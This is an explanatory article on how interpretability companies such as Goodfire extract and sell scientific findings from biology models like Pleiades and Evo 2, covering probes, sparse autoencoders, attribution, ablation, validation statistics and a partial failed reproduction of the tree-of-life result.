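# Selling scientific discoveries extracted from the internals of AI models

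## What is being sold when a company sells insight from inside an AI model?

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks work internally. A few companies now apply it to other organisations' models of DNA, blood and disease, and offer their findings to biologists and hospitals.

Prima Mente, an AI company that works on brain disease, had a model that could detect Alzheimer's disease from a single blood sample. Its staff did not know which signal in the blood the model used, so they could not decide which of thousands of possible biomarkers (measurable signs of a disease in the body) to study with their scarce laboratory time. They brought in Goodfire, an interpretability company in San Francisco, and scientists from both companies worked to trace the model's predictions back to something a person could measure, according to Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers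 for Alzheimer’s detection*.

### Prediction without explanation

Prima Mente's model, Pleiades, is a scientific foundation model, meaning a large neural network trained on raw scientific data, such as DNA sequences, that its owner can then adapt to many tasks. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* gives its size as 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and its training data as 1.9 trillion tokens. Each token stands for either one letter of human DNA or a methyl group, a chemical tag that cells attach to DNA and that affects which genes are active. In the first stage of training, the network repeatedly predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve later predictions. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a nonprofit biology institute in California, works on the same principle. Goodfire's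 chief executive, Eric Ho, described it in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* as a model that takes in a sequence of nucleotides, the letters of DNA, and predicts the next one. Predicting tokens does not by itself diagnose disease, so Prima Mente's researchers added a smaller classifier on top of Pleiades and trained it on blood samples from people with and without Alzheimer's.

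Between its input and its output, a network of this kind computes long lists of intermediate numbers in each layer, called activations or model internals. The parameters stay fixed after training, but the activations change with each input and carry the information about it that later layers use. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) studies a layer of the chess program AlphaZero that turns a single board position into 16,384 such numbers. Prima Mente's classifier takes only activations as input. Pleiades converts each DNA fragment from a patient's blood into a list of numbers, and the classifier combines the lists into one result.

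Nobody labels what these numbers mean, and training does not require it. The algorithm adjusts the parameters until the output is accurate, whether or not a person could follow how the model produces it. Reading neurons one at a time does not help much because, as Ho explains, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so a single neuron helps represent several. The owner of a finished model can therefore run it on the next patient, get a good answer, and learn nothing new about the disease.

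This kind of ignorance causes practical problems. Prima Mente wanted regulatory approval and drug targets, and a probability for each patient provides neither. The model may also rely on something irrelevant, such as a difference in how two clinics stored their samples. Interpretability can reduce this worry but not remove it. In its account of the Alzheimer's work, Goodfire concedes that its methods show which features drive a prediction, but not whether those features reflect the disease or how the data were collected.

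There may also be nothing to learn from the model. Schut and colleagues give three reasons a machine might outperform people: computing power, new ways of reasoning about what people already know, and knowledge people lack. People can learn only the last two. A buyer who pays to have a model's internals examined does not know beforehand which of the three explains its accuracy.

### Four things a customer can buy

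A customer can buy a prediction, such as a score for a blood sample or genetic variant they submit. This is the ordinary business of applied AI. It requires no interpretability, and the customer needs the model again for the next case.

A customer can buy a subscription to a software tool that its staff use to examine the customer's own model. The staff have to know what to look for, and the subscription costs the same even if they find nothing.

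A customer can buy the time of the seller's researchers, who do the searching and bring experience from other models. Unless the contract says otherwise, the customer pays even if the researchers find nothing.

The last of the four is an extracted insight, a statement about the world, such as a candidate biomarker, that somebody obtained by studying a model's internals and that others can use without the model. An example is "The lengths of DNA fragments in the blood differ between people with and without Alzheimer's." A laboratory without access to Pleiades can test this on its own patients. This makes extracted insights the most valuable of the four to science, but awkward to sell, since anyone who reads one can use it.

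Goodfire's public offers touch all four. Its software platform, Silico, is a tool. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises it as a workspace for training and debugging models, with an AI agent that plans and runs experiments and returns results, so the software does part of a hired researcher's job. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, host Nathan Labenz introduces an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer and gives the price as $1,000 per seat per month for enterprise customers. He compares this with the company's staffed research engagements, which sell researchers' time and can easily reach seven figures. At those prices, a $1 million engagement costs as much as a year of Silico for more than 80 people.

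Goodfire's work with Mayo Clinic, the American hospital group, comes closest to a prediction. *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built* describes a database that scores all 4.2 million variants in ClinVar, a public archive of human genetic variants, by how likely each is to cause disease. Goodfire has made the database open source and calls the scores interpretable by design, so a user gets some explanation with each score, though only for one variant at a time.

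The Arc Institute project is harder to classify. Goodfire's researchers broke Evo 2's activations down into features, each of which ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept, and matched many of them to known biology. They also found that the model's internals arrange species in a shape that follows the tree of life. These findings are about Evo 2 itself. They matter a good deal to anyone building the next DNA model, but a biologist who has no use for the model learns rather little about DNA from them.

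That leaves the Alzheimer's project as the clearest case of an extracted insight. Goodfire's scientists studied the model, Pleiades, using probes (small classifiers trained on its activations) and a sparse autoencoder (a second network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features). They concluded that Pleiades relied mainly on fragment length, then built a simple classifier that uses only fragment lengths. This classifier runs without Pleiades, but the evidence for it comes from a small pilot study.

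Even there, the customer does not seem to have paid for the finding itself. Goodfire's account for prospective customers lists its Ember platform as the service provided and the class of biomarkers as an outcome. The opening of Goodfire's *Master Services Agreement* lists hosted software, APIs (interfaces through which a customer's programs can call Goodfire's), tools, documentation, services and "other offerings", but does not name any discovery. An individual order form can override the agreement, so a particular customer may have negotiated for more. Customers want the finding, but they pay for software and labour. The arrangement resembles contract research in the drug industry, where a sponsor pays a laboratory to run the assay whether or not the compound works.

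### Microscope AI

The idea of learning from the insides of a neural network is older than the companies that sell it, and it began as a proposal about AI safety. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), an essay that reconstructs the opinions of Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. Olah worried that people in AI safety seemed to him to have accepted that somebody would build powerful agents, meaning AI systems that take actions in the world, despite the danger. He proposed instead to train a model purely to predict data, use interpretability tools to work out what it had learned, and let people act on that knowledge themselves. This is called microscope AI, and Olah credits it to Nick Cammarata, then a colleague at OpenAI and now at Goodfire.

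Hubinger illustrates the difference with Google Translate. An ordinary user gets translations from it. A microscope would give its user the linguistic knowledge that the system must contain in order to translate, and the user could keep that knowledge after closing the program. Of the four purchases, the translations are predictions, and the linguistic knowledge is the finding that stands without the model. Hubinger returned to the proposal in May 2020, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*.

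Two reservations in the 2019 essay are relevant to today's market. Olah listed four ways interpretability could make AI safer, in order of importance, and put the microscope last, after auditing models for hidden faults, designing them deliberately, and giving them feedback on how they reach an answer. It came last because Olah expected agents to outcompete microscopes by being more useful, unless the field changed its priorities or one careful group of developers got far ahead of everyone else.

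The other reservation is that models may become harder to understand as they improve. Olah guessed that their concepts grow crisper and easier to read up to roughly human-level performance, and after that stay crisp but become alien. Goodfire prefers to work on what Ho calls "narrowly superhuman" models because it thinks these can teach people something new. If Olah is right, the models that yield the most to sell are also the ones in which a finding is hardest to recognise. Experiments can test whether people can learn anything from a model past that point, and chess was a convenient place to try.

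### What the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and plays better than any person. Schut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, looked inside it for ideas that strong players did not already have. One of the researchers, Tom McGrath, later co-founded Goodfire and became its chief scientist.

The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the activations, meaning a list of weights *v*, one per activation. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the line of play that the program preferred and several lines it had rejected. They then looked for the sparsest *v* (smallest sum of absolute weights) that satisfied *v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻* at every step, where *z⁺* stands for the activations along the preferred line and *z⁻* for those along a rejected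 one. This produced many candidates, most of them useless. To filter them, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for one concept and checked whether it then chose the finished program's move in new positions of the same kind. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. A novelty test, which kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games accounted for it better than human games did, removed 27.1% of the rest. Four grandmasters (Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave) then attempted chess puzzles built from the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts unaided. The share of puzzles in which each player found AlphaZero's move rose from 0 to 42%, from 33 to 58%, from 25 to 42% and from 38 to 44%.

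All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are small. Each player faced 12 or 16 puzzles per round, so the percentages work out to 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it, and the weakest gain is a single extra puzzle. When the researchers taught the weaker network, concept examples worked much better than random positions from AlphaZero's games. They ran no such comparison with the grandmasters, so some of the players' gains may come from practice or from a general feel for how the engine plays. Because the filtering kept only concepts that one network could teach another, the result shows that very strong players can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but not what share of them.

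Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, the announcement of a funding round that valued the company at $1.25 billion, cites the chess work as the first proof of concept for its science business. The work is a fair precedent for the principle, because the grandmasters learned something from the model's internals and could use it without the model. It is a weaker precedent for medicine. The researchers never had to put a concept into words, because grandmasters can generalise from examples, whereas a regulator or a drug developer needs to know what to measure. The researchers also picked chess partly because answers are much easier to check there than at the frontier of science or medicine. AlphaZero can evaluate a chess move in moments, while a proposed biomarker has to be tested in new patients.

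Olah wanted microscope AI to make AI safer by replacing agents, but the business that grew out of this idea does not serve that purpose. A hospital that learns something from a DNA model has not given up an agent in exchange. Goodfire also works on shaping and monitoring the behaviour of AI models, which it calls intentional design and presents as a separate pillar from scientific discovery. Whether the discovery business improves safety therefore depends on two questions. The first is whether customers who want biomarkers and disease mechanisms can fund interpretability research, given that they mostly buy software and expert time. The second is whether their money would lead researchers toward methods that make powerful AI systems safer or toward methods that suit the next biology project.

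## How is a scientific finding extracted from a trained model?

A researcher studying the internals of a biology model starts with a trained network, a set of samples, and a question, such as which signal in the blood drives a diagnosis. The researcher usually records the network's activations, probes them for known quantities, breaks them down into features, and estimates which features drive the output. The remaining steps are to remove those features as a check, rebuild the result from things a laboratory can measure, and test it on new samples. Not every project includes every step, and no step can replace another.

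### Recording the activations

Every layer of a network produces its own activations, so the researcher has to choose which to study. To explain a diagnosis, the obvious choice is the layer that feeds the diagnostic classifier, so Goodfire studied the last layer of Pleiades. Simon and Zou (2024) had no single output to explain, so in *InterPLM* they examined all six layers of a small version of ESM-2, a protein language model. ESM-2 learns from protein sequences much as Evo 2 learns from DNA, except that it predicts hidden amino acids, the units that make up a protein. Precedent can also influence the choice. *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering*, a study of errors in detecting large changes to the genome, used layer 26 of Evo 2 and cited Goodfire's earlier work on that layer.

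The researcher then runs the samples through the model and stores the activations. The small ESM-2 produces 320 numbers for each amino acid, and layer 26 of Evo 2 produces lists of 4,096 numbers. The result is a large table with one row per amino acid or DNA fragment and one column per activation.

### Probing for known quantities

A probe tests whether this table contains a property that the researcher already has in mind. The simplest kind is

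*p = sigmoid(w·x + b)*

Here *x* is the list of activations for one input, and *w* is a list of weights of the same length. The product *w·x* multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and *b* is a constant. The function sigmoid(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a number between 0 and 1, so *p* is an estimated probability that the input has the property. An algorithm adjusts only *w* and *b*, using examples with known answers, such as DNA fragments with and without methyl groups. For a quantity like length, the researcher drops the sigmoid and predicts the number directly. In both cases, the researcher judges the predictions on examples held back from training.

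Accuracy is a bad score when a property is rare. If one molecule in 300 contains boron, a probe that always predicts "no boron" is right more than 99% of the time. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC, which measures how well a probe ranks examples without fixing a threshold for a "yes" (*Why2Speak*, 2026). It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three molecules with boron score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two without it score 0.5 and 0.2. They form six pairs of one positive and one negative. The positive molecule scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

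A probe can have a high AUROC even when it detects nothing the model learned in training. At Montai Therapeutics, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, studied a model that designs drug-like molecules by chaining together known chemical reactions. Their probes detected halogens (chlorine, fluorine and similar elements) with an AUROC of 1.000. When they shuffled the labels, the AUROC fell to about 0.5, so the probes had not just memorised the examples. They then ran the same probes on an untrained copy of the network with random parameters. The probes explained 58.1% of the variation in drug-likeness using the untrained network and 58.6% using the trained one. No property gained more than 3.6 percentage points from training. The probes were recovering information already present in the description of the atoms fed into the network. Training had changed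 something, since only the trained network could design good molecules, but these probes could not detect what. The team tried only one random network, though the gaps are so small that a second would probably not change the conclusion.

Even where training did put the information there, the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that the probe may have picked up something that only correlates with the property, or later layers may ignore the property. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that many probes with different weights can reach the same accuracy, so a good score does not identify which direction, if any, the model relies on.

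Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision model that counts black shapes in simple images. In its final layers, a probe could read the total number of shapes from the activations at a single shape's position with over 90% accuracy. But replacing those activations with ones from an image containing a different number of shapes didn't change the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly, but the same kind of swap changed the answer. The study covers only toy images and a single model, but it is enough to show that a probe can find information the model doesn't use and miss information it does.

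### Finding features nobody labelled

A probe can only find what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, which makes it the more promising tool for discovery. Goodfire used a variant called BatchTopK on Pleiades, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, had developed for language models. It consists of an encoder, a decoder and a training objective:

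*f = BatchTopK(W_enc x + b_enc)*

*x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec*

*loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α L_aux*

In the encoder, *x* is again the list of activations for one input. The matrix *W_enc*, which has one row of weights per feature, and the list of constants *b_enc* together give each feature a score. BatchTopK then pools the scores from a batch of *n* inputs, keeps the largest *n × k*, and sets the rest to zero. With 1,000 inputs and *k* = 64, it keeps 64,000 scores. A complicated input may have 100 active features and a simple one five, whereas the older TopK rule keeps the same number for every input. The remaining scores for one input form the list *f*, the feature activations.

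The decoder is trained to reconstruct *x* from *f*. The matrix *W_dec* has one column per feature, and each column is a direction in the space of the original activations. The reconstruction *x̂* is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus the constants in *b_dec*. The loss is the squared difference between *x* and *x̂*, summed over all the activations and over the batch, plus a term *L_aux* with a small weight *α*. This term keeps features from becoming permanently inactive by training the inactive ones to reconstruct what the active ones missed. After training, a fixed cutoff replaces the batch rule so that one patient's features don't depend on which other patients are in the batch. Bussmann and his co-authors set the cutoff to the smallest activation kept in a batch, averaged over many batches.

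The dictionary usually has several times as many features as the original list has activations. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes an autoencoder that rewrites 2,560 activations as 16,384 features, of which exactly 64 are active for each amino acid. A person can look through 64 features, and each may stand for one thing.

An autoencoder's features may not be meaningful, because nothing in its loss rewards meaning. Bussmann and colleagues showed that their variant reconstructs activations better than TopK does, but did not directly test whether people find its features easier to understand. The dictionary may also depend on the random starting point of training. A S and colleagues trained the same autoencoder repeatedly from different starting points and looked for each feature's closest match in another run. On a similarity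 scale where 1 means identical directions, the closest matches averaged 0.237, against 0.214 for random dictionaries. Only 2.7% of features had a match above 0.5. Larger models may give more consistent features, but this result is a reason to retrain the autoencoder before basing a claim on a single feature.

### Giving a feature a name

Features come out of training as numbered columns without names. To name one, researchers collect the inputs on which it is most active and check what those inputs have in common. Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, did this for ESM2 and linked many of its features to terms in the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes and proteins do. According to MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, a protein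 that the model represents with, for example, 480 neurons spreads out over perhaps 20,000 features. The team then gave the AI model Claude the features and the known facts about each protein, and Claude described the features in plain English. It described one as representing proteins that carry ions or amino acids across cell membranes. Others matched particular protein families or the senses of smell and taste. In every autoencoder the team trained, the features were easier to interpret than the model's own neurons.

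Simon and Zou scored the match between features and labels more formally, using Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database. Precision is the share of a feature's activating amino acids that have a given label. Recall is the share of regions with that label in which the feature is active at least once. They combined the two into F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and counted a feature as matched if its F1 exceeded 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. They measured recall by region because features can be very specific. One feature was active on only two amino acids in a region hundreds long. Its recall would be 0.011 if counted by amino acid, although it was active in every such region in the test.

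By this measure, up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a known concept, against at most 46 neurons. The gap was smaller as a proportion, about 25% of the features against 14% of the neurons, but the features covered 143 concepts and the neurons only 15. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's parameters and repeated the process, they found features for individual types of amino acid but none for these biological concepts. The features for biological concepts therefore depended on training, which was not so for the drug-design model.

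This method makes new biology hard to identify, because a feature gets a name only if biologists have already described what it responds to and entered it in a database. These databases are incomplete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that, as of 2025, the main catalogue of short functional patterns in the proteins of complex organisms held only about 350 entries. In *InterPLM*, Swiss-Prot labels covered fewer than 20% of features. An unnamed feature might be an undiscovered mechanism, a known one that nobody recorded, a quirk of the autoencoder, or an artefact of how a laboratory handled its samples. The last is a real possibility, since *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* reports features for technical signals as well as biological ones.

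You can't tell which of these it is from the feature alone. Simon and Zou found a protein that strongly activated a feature for a pattern called the Nudix box. Swiss-Prot did not list the pattern in that protein, but a second database did. Finding this gap in Swiss-Prot was useful, but it told biologists nothing new. Simon and Zou also trained 20 autoencoders for each layer and kept the one whose features best matched Swiss-Prot. This rule is sensible, but it favours known biology and could discard an autoencoder whose features capture more new biology.

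Adams et al. (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, are more hopeful and treat useful features with no known function as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms. James Fraser, a biophysicist who did not work on the ESM2 study, was more doubtful. "We've got AI interpreting AI", he said in Lius, *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent*, adding that it is very hard to work out what the features reveal. Gujral himself expects people to learn new biology by examining models' internals only "at some point", once the models are much more powerful.

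A feature's name also needs testing on data other than the data used to choose it. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for DNA models, tested Evo 2's feature for viral DNA embedded in bacterial genomes on new genomes. The feature gave clear signals in some genomes and noisy signals in others.

### Which features drive the output?

A feature's name describes what activates it. Whether the model's diagnosis depends on it is a separate matter, and this is where attribution comes in. For a feature *i*,

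*aᵢ = fᵢ × ∂y/∂fᵢ*

Here *fᵢ* is the feature's activation on one input and *y* is the output of interest, such as the classifier's score for disease before the sigmoid turns it into a probability. The gradient *∂y/∂fᵢ* is the rate at which *y* rises as *fᵢ* rises slightly with everything else held fixed. Their product *aᵢ* estimates how much the feature adds to the score. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all features, so attribution takes little compute even with 16,000 features.

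An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that three features have these values for one patient:

| Feature | Activation | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |

The first feature pushes the score toward disease and the second pushes it away. The third contributes nothing because it is inactive in this patient, but it has the largest gradient, so it would matter a great deal in a patient whose data activated it. Averaging attributions over many patients ranks the features for the model as a whole.

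Researchers can check an attribution by ablation, which means removing the feature and running the rest of the model again. To remove the feature, they subtract its contribution from the activations, *x̃ = x − fᵢdᵢ*, where *dᵢ* is the feature's column in *W_dec* and *x̃* is the edited list of activations. Removing the first feature in the example should lower the score by 0.6. If the score was 1.0, it should fall to 0.4, and the estimated probability of disease should fall from 73% to 60%.

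The real drop may be quite different, because the gradient gives the slope only at the current point, and 2.0 is far from 0. Suppose the score rises by 0.9 per unit until the feature reaches 1, and by only 0.3 per unit after that. The gradient at 2.0 is 0.3, so attribution predicts a drop of 0.6, but removing the feature lowers the score by 1.2. Features can also be redundant. If a later layer needs only one of two features, removing either changes little, but removing both changes a lot. The edited activations may also be unlike any the model encountered in training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, therefore recommends treating large attributions as a shortlist to check by ablation.

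The shortlist is fairly good for predicting the model's output. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) removed single features from several language models. Among removals that had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a prediction based on a probe. One reason a probe can fail so badly is that it may cover only the last position in a text, so it predicts no change from removing a feature that is active only at earlier positions.

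First-order estimates do much worse at predicting how one layer's features affect the next layer's. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) tested pairs of TopK autoencoders on small language models. Removing one feature changed which features the next autoencoder selected in 74–89% of cases, but first-order estimates assume that the selection stays the same. In one pair, Li's correction, which repeats the selection, cut the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. But the corrected estimates did worse than the uncorrected ones at predicting the model's output on a grammar task.

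Ablation needs a comparison too, since removing any part of a network may disturb it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a language model instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked the model's features by how closely they aligned with a probe for truthfulness, and separately by gradient. The top 100 features on each list shared only 12. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features from the probe's list alone flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Removing the features found only by the probe mostly changed the probe's own reading.

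The evidence from removing a feature also depends on what researchers measure afterwards. A S and colleagues removed single features from the drug-design model's activations and found large, specific effects on their probes. They did not have the model design molecules again, and they say that the result does not establish an effect on its behaviour. Goodfire's written account of the Alzheimer's project describes using gradient attribution to pick out nine features that account for most of the classifier's performance, but does not describe an ablation. Judging by Guo's results, attribution probably got the direction of the nine features' effects right, but the size of those effects is less certain.

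### Rebuilding the result from things a laboratory can measure

A feature is a column in an autoencoder. To turn it into a finding that works without the model, researchers look for something measurable that rises and falls with it, then check whether a simple model using only such measurements performs nearly as well. This is called distillation into a simple model. The simple model is usually logistic regression, which has the same formula as the probe, *p = sigmoid(w·x + b)*, except that *x* now holds quantities such as a concentration or an average length. Each weight shows how strongly one measurement counts for or against the disease.

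In their Alzheimer's work, Goodfire's researchers took seven summary measures of DNA fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome. This gave them 2,478 candidate measurements for a training group of only 81 people, so some would separate patients from healthy people by luck. The researchers therefore drew 100 random resamples of the group, repeated the selection on each, and kept only the 11 measurements selected in at least 90 of them. This removes measurements that depend on a few unusual people, but not those that reflect a peculiarity of the whole group.

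Distillation often means training a small model to imitate a large one's outputs. In Goodfire's looser version, the researchers used Pleiades to decide where to look, then chose the 11 measurements by how well they distinguished patients from healthy people. If the resulting small model performs well, that shows the measurements predict the disease, which is what a hospital cares about, but it is weaker evidence that the large model works the same way. A direct check would be whether the two models give similar scores to the same people, including those both get wrong.

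### Testing on new data

The last step is to apply the finished simple model, with its weights fixed, to people whose data was not used at any earlier stage. *G4SAINT enables interpretable prediction of RNA G-quadruplex binding proteins*, for example, kept its test proteins out of the training of both the sparse autoencoder and the final predictor. New patients from a different hospital are a harder test than patients set aside from the original group, because the way samples are collected and stored changes too.

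The smaller the new group, the less certain the AUROC. Goodfire's test group had 25 people. If 12 of them were patients and 13 were healthy (an invented split), there would be 156 pairs of one patient and one healthy person to compare. Moving one patient from the highest score to the lowest would reverse 13 of those pairs and lower the AUROC by about 0.08. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. A common way to get one is to draw 25 people at random from the 25, allowing repeats, recalculate the AUROC, do this thousands of times, and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

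For the 11 measurements, Goodfire reports an AUROC of 0.78 with an interval from 0.56 to 0.95. A test at the low end would be barely better than chance, and one at the high end would be excellent. Intervals narrow roughly with the square root of the number of people, so halving the width of this one would take about 100 people. A larger sample would not correct a bias that the old and new groups share, because the interval accounts only for chance in who was sampled.

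## What did the Arc Institute and Mayo Clinic projects find inside Evo 2?

Goodfire carried out several of these steps on Evo 2, first with the Arc Institute, which built the model, and then with Mayo Clinic. The Arc project confirmed that Evo 2 had learned much of textbook biology from raw DNA. The Mayo project used the model's activations to build a very accurate predictor of harmful mutations. Neither project has yet extracted an insight that was new to biology, as Goodfire claims its Alzheimer's work did. The closest either has come is a single genetic variant linked to hearing loss.

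### A model that anyone can open

Arc trained Evo 2 on more than 9.3 trillion nucleotides (DNA letters) from over 128,000 whole genomes, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025). The genomes come from all three domains of life: bacteria, archaea (single-celled organisms that look like bacteria but form a separate branch) and eukaryotes, which include plants and animals. The model comes in versions with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters and can process up to 1 million nucleotides at once. For safety, Arc left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms.

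Arc released a preprint in February 2025, along with the model's parameters, code and training data, and *Nature* published the paper in 2026. Goodfire was a partner in the research, and all seven people who wrote its own account, *Interpreting Evo 2* (February 2025), are also listed as authors in Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026). The people who reported the findings therefore had a stake in the model and in the method. Because the model, code and data are public, though, anyone with a large enough graphics processor can repeat the analysis, and two people later did so for one of the results.

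### Features in layer 26

Goodfire trained sparse autoencoders on several layers of the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 and settled on layer 26 of 32, because its features looked the most biologically interesting at first inspection. This is later in the network than the layers Goodfire usually studies in language models. The company guesses that a model that predicts one of a few letters needs fewer final layers to turn its intermediate results into a prediction than a model that predicts one of many thousands of word fragments. The researchers trained the autoencoder on equal amounts of eukaryotic and prokaryotic DNA (prokaryotes are the bacteria and archaea) to find features specific to each group and features common to both.

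Some of the features mark stretches of sequence, such as the parts of DNA that code for proteins. Others mark the boundaries between exons, the segments of a gene that a cell keeps, and introns, the segments it cuts out before making the protein. There are features for functional RNA molecules, including transfer RNA, which brings amino acids to the cell's protein-making machinery. Others respond to viral DNA, both in prophages (viral genomes inserted into a bacterium's genome) and in CRISPR regions, where bacteria store fragments of DNA from past viruses.

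The most striking features track α-helices and β-sheets, the coils and pleated strands that proteins fold into. Evo 2's training data is all DNA, but a protein takes its shape only after the cell copies the gene into RNA and translates the RNA into amino acids. Some information about protein shape apparently helps predict the next letter of a gene.

Goodfire checked the features in two ways. First, it compared their activations with biologists' existing annotations of bacterial genomes. For one region of the *E. coli* genome, which contains a run of transfer RNA genes and a gene for a protein called EF-Tu, the researchers also mapped the features onto a structure predicted by AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's protein model. The helix and sheet features were active in the matching parts of the structure. Second, Goodfire applied the F1 score that Simon and Zou had used for proteins to a large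 set of features and known biological concepts. Goodfire reports that this validated many of the features, but its public account does not give the proportion.

Both checks match features to existing records, so they can confirm only known biology, as with the protein models. Goodfire hoped to extract "previously hidden biological knowledge" from Evo 2, but its account gives no example. Goodfire's *Life Sciences*, a page for prospective customers, covers the Arc, Mayo and Alzheimer's projects but uses the phrase "first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model only for the Alzheimer's result. The company therefore does not count the Evo 2 features as a finding of that kind.

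The unnamed features could represent new biology, but a biologist would have to test one in the laboratory to find out. Arc's account of the year after the preprint describes a lot of laboratory work, but none of it starts from a feature. Arc's researchers used Evo 2 to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the 285 designs they tested could multiply and attack the right bacteria. They also designed 24 stretches of DNA meant to be more accessible in one type of human cell than in another, and 4 of them showed more than a twofold difference. These results came from the model's output and did not require anyone to understand how the model works.

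Interpretability might yet help with design work through steering, which means raising or lowering a feature's activation while the model generates DNA. Users can tell a language model what they want in words, but Evo 2 accepts only DNA, so steering would give its users control they lack. Goodfire reported "early signs of life" when it tried to steer Evo 2 toward particular protein structures, but said this was considerably harder than steering a language model.

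For now, the features are mostly useful to people who build or rely on DNA models, who can use them to check whether a prediction draws on a gene's structure or on an artefact. But even a feature with a convincing name can be noisy in a new genome, as the LAMBDA benchmark showed for the prophage feature.

### Does Evo 2 contain the tree of life?

In August 2025 Goodfire made a more ambitious claim in *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2*. It reported that Evo 2's activations reproduce the evolutionary distances between species, with bacterial species lying along a curved surface where close relatives are near each other. Biologists measure these distances on a tree of species whose branch lengths reflect how much the DNA has changed. The distance between two species is the total length of the branches connecting them.

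The company's researchers took more than 2,400 bacterial species from the Genome Taxonomy Database, a public reference tree. For each species, they sampled 4,000-letter stretches that together covered about 5% of the genome, ran them through the model and recorded the activations at layer 24. They averaged the activations over the last 2,000 letters of each stretch, where the model has enough context, and then across all the stretches to get one list of 4,096 numbers per species.

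The researchers measured the distance between two species in three ways. The simplest was cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the two lists of numbers. The second was meant to allow for the curvature. They linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbours and took the shortest route through the links, much as one measures the distance between two cities along the ground instead of through the Earth. For the third, they trained a linear projection from the 4,096 numbers to 10, so that angles between species in the smaller space would match distances on the tree. The projection has 40,960 weights, enough to fit a lot of accidental detail, so they tested it on whole branches of the tree that they had held out of training, about a fifth of the species.

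In October 2025 Jake Yukich and a partner tried to repeat the result in four and a half days, on one graphics processor, as a project for ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers. They describe the attempt in *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026). They used 2,458 species and followed Goodfire's steps as closely as the published description allowed. The correlations with evolutionary distance were much weaker:

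| Distance between species | Goodfire | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance between activations | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Shortest route through nearest neighbours | 0.78 | 0.379 |
| Angle in the learned 10-dimensional space | 0.98 | 0.504 |

The first row gives rank correlations, which measure only how consistently the two distances rise together. The other two rows give ordinary correlations, which measure how close the points are to a straight line. The square of an ordinary correlation is the share of the variation that the line accounts for, so 0.98 corresponds to 96% and 0.504 to about 25%.

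Yukich and his partner think the most likely cause is the choice of species. They took theirs from three blocks of Evo 2's training data, which may have put many species on some branches of the tree and very few on others, while Goodfire may have sampled more evenly. Sparse branches would also damage the network of neighbours. Goodfire's post does not list the species it used or several of the training settings, so they had to guess.

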